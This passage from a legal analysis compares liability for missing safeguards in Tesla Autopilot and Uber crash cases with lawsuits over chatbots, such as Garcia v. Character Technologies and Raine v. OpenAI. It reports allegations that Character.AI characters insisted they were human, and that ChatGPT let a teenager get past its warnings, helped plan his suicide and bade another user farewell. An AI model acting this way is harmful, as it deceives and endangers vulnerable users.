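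Tesla also warned that the verdict would punish companies for adding safety features, because any feature may embolden a few reckless drivers. This argument is serious when applied to emergency braking. If a carmaker has to pay because brakes designed for one kind of obstacle did not work for another, it may conclude that it would have been better off not fitting them. The argument is much less convincing when applied to a geofence that keeps automatic steering off roads it was not designed for. Automatic steering is mainly a convenience, and restricting it in this way would not have taken any protection away from McGee, provided the emergency brakes stayed on.

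### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found that a defect in the car was a legal cause of the harm. It made the same finding about McGee's negligence, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee, who had already settled separately with the plaintiffs.

The jury valued Angulo's injuries at $70 million, of which Tesla owed its one-third share, $23.1 million. Tesla's share for Benavides's estate was $19.5 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, more than four fifths of the total of about $243 million. Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

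The jurors found a defect but did not specify which of the three missing safeguards persuaded them, so Tesla asked for a new trial if the evidence was too weak on any one theory. It also objected to evidence about Elon Musk's predictions, other accidents, and its handling of the data from McGee's car. Bloom had found before the trial that Tesla did not hide or destroy that data in bad faith, but Tesla said the plaintiffs' lawyers had still suggested a cover-up.

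Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. According to Carrier Management (2026), she said the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the case as pending that summer.

The Chamber and other business groups asked the court to reject a "duty to adopt non-standard automotive features". If the court accepted that description, an industry could come close to setting its own legal standard by leaving a safeguard out, which the court in *The T.J. Hooper* refused to allow in negligence. If the court ruled for Tesla only because these plaintiffs had not proved that a geofence or a lockout would have prevented this crash, later plaintiffs could still bring better evidence.

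The punitive damages are more vulnerable on appeal than the finding of a defect. Florida requires proof of something close to criminal recklessness, and in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025) a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla says the evidence there was essentially the same. According to Electrek, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive award to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million. Tesla would still owe about $170 million in total, far more than lengthening a lockout would probably have cost.

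### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data:

- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The radar detected Herzberg. The software classified her as a vehicle, then changed its mind several times. With each change it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to work out that she was crossing the car's path.
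- **1.2 seconds:** The software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, in case of a false alarm.
- **0.2 seconds:** The delay ended. By then braking could not prevent the crash, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, as Uber had designed it to do in that situation.

At roughly 43 miles an hour, the car travelled about 19 metres during the one-second delay. A rough calculation suggests that braking hard from the start of that second would not have prevented the collision but might have halved the speed at which the car hit Herzberg.

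The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving because two systems that both control the brakes can interfere with each other. The one-second delay in braking was meant to prevent needless braking, which can also cause accidents. But Uber had removed one safeguard and delayed another on the assumption that the operator would be watching, and it alerted her only a fifth of a second before the impact.

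Vasquez was looking at her phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and inadequate measures against the complacency that sets in when a machine usually drives well. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

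The software also made no allowance for people crossing outside a marked crossing (Fortune, 2019). This was a failure of hazard analysis, because some people will certainly jaywalk on city streets. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. The company had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, it could have fixed the problem with the sensors already on the car.

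Arizona prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Herzberg's husband and daughter had settled with Uber within two weeks of her death.

No court therefore had to decide whether the car was defective or whether Uber had been negligent. A trial of Vasquez might have brought out the evidence about the design, but only as part of her defence. The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent others and does not decide liability. Federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although courts can sometimes admit its staff's factual findings.

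### Settlements and defence wins

Tesla has also won cases. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury found for the company. Other plaintiffs have lost before trial because they lacked expert evidence. In *Djemil v. Tesla Inc* (2023), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, the plaintiffs claimed that a Model X had accelerated by itself and that its systems for reducing the harm of a collision were defective. The judge ruled for Tesla because the plaintiffs had not produced evidence that could support either claim.

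In January 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim that a faulty Tesla touchscreen had made a driver lose control. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the plaintiff had no expert, and that the court required one for claims about complex software and vehicle controls. The same requirement would apply to claims about driver assistance, which this case did not involve. Barr's team produced an 800-page report on Toyota's software, and few injured people can afford that kind of analysis unless a lawyer expects a large award.

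Since the *Benavides* verdict, Tesla has settled at least two more cases over deaths. One arose from a 2023 crash that involved Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system, and that had also prompted a federal defect investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

The other case, described in Lambert's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (2026), concerned a Model S that drove into a parked fire engine on a California motorway at about four in the morning. Autopilot was on, and the car was going about 70 miles an hour. The crash killed the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and badly hurt his brother. The argument was partly about marketing. In May 2025, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria let the family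 pursue a claim that Tesla had misrepresented what the system could do, and found the name "Autopilot" itself misleading. He dismissed a separate claim that Tesla had concealed the system's limits.

A legal claim about marketing can succeed without proof that a safeguard was feasible, but the company can also address it with a less expensive change than adding the safeguard. Tesla could change the name and leave the monitoring as it was.

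The terms of the fire engine settlement are secret. Confidentiality may suit both sides, but it keeps other engineers from learning what the company's documents contained. In *Bookout*, engineers could learn such details from the testimony.

### Codes, standards and company records

Ethics codes and engineering licences played no significant part in any of these cases. The plaintiffs in *Bookout* and *Benavides* had to show that a defect existed and that it caused the harm. Evidence about whether Toyota's programmers or Tesla's designers had followed a professional code would not have proved either point.

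The plaintiffs did not sue any individual engineers either. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) lists three Toyota companies and a supplier as defendants, and in *Benavides* the manufacturer was the only defendant at trial. The only person convicted over the Uber crash was the operator, who had no say in the one-second delay. Her conviction shows that a human serving as the last safeguard can be blamed when other safeguards are missing.

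Technical standards helped different sides in the two cases. In *Bookout*, Koopman used published guidelines for car software to show that Toyota's methods fell short of accepted practice. In *Benavides*, Tesla relied on the Society of Automotive Engineers' definitions, under which Autopilot is a "Level 2" system and the driver must supervise it at all times. Those definitions do not show that drivers will actually supervise the system, or that a company may ignore a record of 23 strikeouts.

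Company records were more persuasive than codes or standards. Barr could examine Toyota's source code, and the logs from McGee's car showed how often he had defeated the monitoring. Uber's data showed, to a fraction of a second, when its software had identified the danger. An engineer who wants a safeguard can use the same kind of evidence before anyone is hurt. For instance, a weekly count of drivers who reset the system after a strikeout would make it hard for a manager to call the problem hypothetical.

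None of the verdicts sets a rule for later cases, and another jury could hear the same evidence about Autopilot and find for Tesla. Bloom's rulings may persuade other judges but do not bind them. A published decision by the Eleventh Circuit would bind federal courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, though Florida's state courts could still interpret Florida law differently.

After a jury awarded $243 million over a system without a geofence, a carmaker's lawyers may advise it to add one. But the company may also decide to settle future cases sooner, and a settlement does not require it to change the car.

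### The driver's own fault

A driver's carelessness often reduces what a manufacturer must pay but does not by itself excuse a missing safeguard. In *Benavides*, the jury found McGee twice as responsible as Tesla but still held Tesla liable. In *Bexiga*, the punch press case, the New Jersey court had gone further and barred the manufacturer from using the worker's carelessness as a defense.

That approach suits driver monitoring fairly well. Monitoring is meant to deal with drivers who stop paying attention, so it makes little sense to cite a driver's inattention as a reason the car did not need it. Uber's operator also stopped paying attention, and the NTSB treated complacency as something the company should have planned for. A manufacturer can still argue that its monitoring was good enough, or that better monitoring would have made no difference.

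However, the outcome depends heavily on who was hurt. Benavides and Angulo had done nothing wrong, so the award was not reduced for any fault of their own. If McGee had been injured and sued Tesla himself, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out. Those states bar recovery by a plaintiff who is mostly to blame. In a state that only reduces the award, such as California, a driver with McGee's share of the fault and $10 million in losses could recover $3.3 million.

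These rules give a company less reason to protect its own customers than the people around them, at least when the customers are likely to be careless. Luegenbiehl and Davis's definition of the public leads to a similar result for drivers who understand the system's limits. But McGee may not have understood them. He knew that he was responsible for stopping, yet he believed that the car would not hit a parked vehicle. Tesla had once shown a video with the words "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that he saw it, but if a company encourages drivers to think that the car doesn't need them, it is hard to justify relying entirely on them to know otherwise.

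A manufacturer has a better defence when the driver deliberately overrode the system than when the driver was inattentive. McGee's foot on the accelerator suspended the system's speed limit, but the steering stayed on because he never pressed the pedal more than about a fifth of the way down. In a later crash in Texas, a Tesla hit a family's house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the pedal all the way down.

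A car designed to refuse to accelerate towards a house could trap a driver if it misjudged the situation, because drivers sometimes need full power quickly, for example to get off a railway crossing. A plaintiff who argued that the car should have had this safeguard would have to show that it could tell the two situations apart. A longer lockout for a driver with 23 strikeouts would not require the car to make that distinction, since he could still drive it himself.

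## Court cases over chatbots

No jury appears to have decided yet whether a missing safeguard in a chatbot caused a death. The most detailed ruling comes from a Florida judge who had to assume that the complaint was true, and the largest group of lawsuits, against OpenAI in California, is still at an early stage. Most claims about what the chatbots did in these cases are therefore unproven.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

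Character.AI is an app for talking with chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia's complaint against its maker, Character Technologies, alleges that her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes romantically or sexually, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. His schoolwork suffered and he left the basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few affectionate messages with the character, and took his own life.

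The defendants asked for dismissal before anyone had produced evidence, so in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway took these allegations as true. Garcia objected to some of what the characters had written, including remarks about suicide. She also objected to the design of the app:

- It did not check users' ages.
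- It gave users no way to report a problem.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.
- The company had programmed the characters with human mannerisms, such as stuttering, and many insisted that they were real people.

The company argued that it had no special relationship with Sewell and so no duty to protect him from himself. Conway agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for treating control over an app like a hospital's custody of a patient. But under a broader Florida rule, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control it, has a duty "to lessen the risk or see that sufficient precautions are taken". This rule is closer to a duty to build safeguards than anything in NSPE's code, although it doesn't specify which precautions to take. Conway held only that Garcia had alleged enough to establish the duty, not that the company had breached it.

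### Design and content

Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. Mealey's (2025), in *Judge*, reported that a chatbot is a product under Florida law, and Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* takes a similarly broad view in its title. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* reads the ruling more narrowly, and the order supports that reading. Conway held that the app was a product only to the extent that the claims arose from flaws in the app itself, not from the ideas or expressions it contained.

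An age check clearly falls on the design side of that line because it works the same way whatever the characters write. A self-harm filter is harder to classify because it blocks some words based on their content. A parent can say she is suing over the missing filter, and the company can reply that she is really suing over the ideas it would have removed. Conway counted the inability to exclude indecent content as a design complaint, which suggests that a missing filter can qualify.

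She also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If later courts take that literally, the line will exclude few claims, since almost any harmful sentence is possible only because the company did nothing to stop it.

### Free speech

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit. Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as a shop can defend its customers' right to buy beer. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared the characters to those in video games, which the Constitution protects, but didn't explain why the comparison held. Conway drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a person makes any expressive choice when a language model determines what to remove from a website.

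Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) overstates the ruling in its title. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the company free to raise the point again with better arguments.

If a higher court holds that chatbot output is speech, some safeguards will be easier to require than others. A company would have a much stronger objection to a ban on discussing suicide than to a reminder to take a break after three hours, because the reminder has nothing to do with anyone's ideas and the ban would also cover discussion of novels, news and grief.

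### The settlement and the bankruptcy

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether an age check or a filter would have saved Sewell. Character Technologies had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, a stricter safeguard than most of those Garcia had said were missing.

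Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company partly blamed "potential litigation related liabilities". It owed more than $50 million, and Disney had offered $20 million for its assets, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In December the company announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to the court's approval.

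A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company. Families with open claims are usually paid after secured lenders, and may recover only part of what they are owed unless insurance covers the rest. A buyer can often take over the business without its old liabilities. States can generally continue lawsuits to enforce their laws, though not to collect money. Dozens of attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and age checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

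Claims against Google may now be worth more because it is not bankrupt. Garcia had alleged that Google supplied technology and computing power for the app, and Conway allowed claims against Google as a component maker and for knowingly helping.

The bankruptcy also shows that liability is limited as a reason to build safeguards, because a start-up that cannot pay damages for one death has little financial reason to spend money on preventing another. Tesla's share of the compensation in *Benavides*, before punitive damages, was about $43 million, more than the winning bid for all of Character.AI.

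### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the California cases

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Three of their allegations concern safeguards:

- **Crisis referral:** ChatGPT gave Adam crisis line numbers but let him talk his way past its warnings, and went on to help him plan.
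- **Ending the conversation:** OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. Nothing ended the conversation or alerted anybody.
- **Testing:** OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of the model, GPT-4o, into a week so that it could launch before a Google product.

The parents want a court to order OpenAI to check users' ages, offer parental controls, automatically end conversations about self-harm, and make the chatbot refuse questions about self-harm methods however the user phrases them.

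Other families make similar claims. Zane Shamblin, 23, told ChatGPT on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life, and it allegedly replied with a farewell, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts. On 3 February, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that twelve lawsuits be coordinated, including the Shamblin and Raine cases. OpenAI supported the plan and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all the cases, including any challenge to the complaints, until a new judge took over.

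The request for coordination criticises ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, humanlike manner, tendency to agree with users, and lack of guardrails. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that, of the eight cases the request discussed, five concerned deaths and four included claims of negligence per se. The request cites California's law against deliberately helping or encouraging a suicide. That law will be hard to apply to software because it requires proof that a person or company acted deliberately.

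By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him, and a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father, a civil engineer, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself.

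### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would defeat the claims of strict product liability but not those of negligence.

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025, OpenAI also blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. The company said that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its rules by getting around the safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A rule against misuse is only a warning, and a company that serves teenagers can expect some of them to ignore it. The referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, because they show that a safeguard existed and often worked. But they also suggest that the system detected the danger repeatedly and continued anyway, like the car that recorded 23 strikeouts for its driver and still let him use Autopilot.

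OpenAI has a stronger defence when the person harmed is someone other than the user. A woman sued the company in a Florida federal court over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is weaker if he told ChatGPT his plan than if he only asked questions that gave no warning of an attack, such as when the campus opened.

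OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability as the publisher of information someone else provided. Because of this law, people usually cannot sue a social network over a stranger's post. The law fits a chatbot poorly, since the company's own model composes the answer. OpenAI might have a fair argument when ChatGPT repeats a passage from a web page, but not when it writes its own reply to a suicidal teenager.

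Section 230 may not bar claims about design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive too fast. The suit could proceed because it concerned Snap's own feature rather than anything a user had published. Conway's order in *Garcia* does not mention Section 230, and no court appears to have decided whether the statute protects a chatbot's answers in a case like *Raine*.

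### Lawsuits by states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the Florida suit as based on concerns similar to those in the later suits. Those suits mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They allege that some guardrails are easy to get around and that OpenAI has released successive models without enough safety testing. Iowa adds a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. These are all still allegations.

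As with the lawsuits over the name "Autopilot", a company can respond to a claim of deception by promising less instead of building more.

### Speech, choice and long conversations

Unlike a robot that hits a pedestrian, a chatbot can lead to a suicide only through what the user believes and decides. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between someone else's earlier negligence and the death, with exceptions such as when a hospital has the patient in its custody. This rule makes less sense when the missing safeguard was meant to protect people already thinking about suicide, because their choice is the danger it was supposed to address.

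It is also harder to show what a safeguard would have changed, because replaying a conversation is reliable only up to the first answer the safeguard alters.

A chatbot's behaviour is learned, so there may be no faulty line of code to find. It can also change during a conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. The chatbot might correctly suggest a crisis line at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. A developer that tests only with single questions will miss this failure, and the people most at risk may be those who talk to the chatbot for hours.

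A safeguard that is too sensitive can flag many people who are not in danger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million weekly users would have 150,000 such users. A detector that caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 135,000 people correctly and 998,500 by mistake. About 12 per cent of the people it flagged would be in danger.

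Whether that is acceptable depends on how the developer responds. Showing a million people a phone number they don't need does little harm. Ending their conversations would cut off nurses, novelists and people worried about a friend, and sending police to their homes would be far worse. A developer can therefore use a sensitive detector to offer help, but needs much better evidence before taking drastic action.

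### Whether a safer design was available

The families' best argument is that OpenAI already had most of the safeguard. If the allegation about the 377 flagged messages is true, the moderation software had detected the danger, but its score wasn't connected to the conversation. That connection would be an interlock, which an expert could describe and test without retraining the model. Chambers finds that courts increasingly ask whether a particular feature resembles a safety mechanism that product liability law already covers, which helps this argument.

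Under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), plaintiffs in California strict liability cases can also use later improvements to a product as evidence. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm. OpenAI can reply that nobody knew how to make such improvements when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024.

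OpenAI's best argument is that a design has to be judged by its effect on all users. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, it is not enough that an alternative design would have prevented the plaintiff's harm if it would also have created equal or greater dangers elsewhere. Some people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and ending the conversation might leave them alone when they most need help. Test results do not settle which design is safer overall, because the tests measure how often a chatbot gives bad answers and not how many users die.

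That is a serious objection to ending conversations automatically, but a weak one to having the chatbot stay in the conversation, keep offering help, and firmly refuse to assist with a plan after repeated high-confidence warnings. Few users would lose anything by that refusal. The families also have an advantage in California because, under *Barker*, OpenAI must justify the design once they have shown that the design caused the harm. Gaps in the evidence could therefore count against the company.

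### Statutes and bills

Legislators can require safeguards before courts settle these questions. California's SB 243, the first item below, took effect in January 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | What companies must build or do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Maintain a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, including referral to a crisis service; tell users that the chatbot is not human if they could be misled; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material for minors |
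| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service; remind users that they are not talking to a human |
| California AB 1064 | Vetoed in October 2025 | Keep companion chatbots from children unless they are not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm and certain other harms |
| GUARD Act | Federal bill from October 2025 | Check users' ages and bar minors from AI companions |
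| Senator Marsha Blackburn's AI framework | Federal proposal from December 2025 | Take care in designing and running AI platforms to prevent foreseeable harm; meet minimum safeguards that the Federal Trade Commission would set |

Under SB 243, a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has the protocol. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, which would give courts and engineers some of the data they now lack.

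The law might not have helped Adam Raine, even if it had been in force. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT had referred him to help more than 100 times, so the company could have argued that its protocol was working. His parents would then have had to rely on the wider duty to prevent harmful content, but the law does not specify how well the protocol has to work. The law also covers only chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, and OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general tool.

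AB 1064 would have been much stricter because it based its requirements on what the chatbot was capable of rather than on the company's procedures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. The objection has some force, since no developer can promise that a language model will never produce a particular kind of answer.

Of the five proposals, Blackburn's comes closest to writing a general duty of care into statute. That duty alone would add little to the one Conway found in ordinary Florida law. The proposal's list of minimum safeguards is more useful, because engineers could design systems to meet it and a jury could check whether the company had followed it.

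### Engineers' professional duties

No pleading or ruling in these cases is known to rely on engineers' professional duties. Conway based the company's duty on the risk it had created, and her order does not mention an engineering code or licence. The California request for coordination presents the cases as product liability claims.

Individual engineers have been sued over chatbots, unlike in the cases over cars. Garcia sued Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the former Google engineers who founded Character Technologies, and alleged that they had written much of the model's code themselves. She argued that a Florida court had jurisdiction over them because they and the company were effectively the same, and did not rely on any duty imposed by their profession. Conway left the question of jurisdiction open until Garcia had gathered more evidence.

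According to the complaint, Google refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot by the same two engineers, citing its safety policies, and its employees warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Conway held that these allegations could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. The employees had done roughly what engineers should do under NSPE's code when they see a danger, and their warnings became part of the case against Google, which had allegedly gone on to help release Character.AI.

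The lawsuit closest to a professional claim concerns medicine. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for reducing her medication. They can make that argument because a person needs a licence to do the same work. A family that blames the engineering has no equivalent rule to cite, because the people who built ChatGPT did not need a licence.
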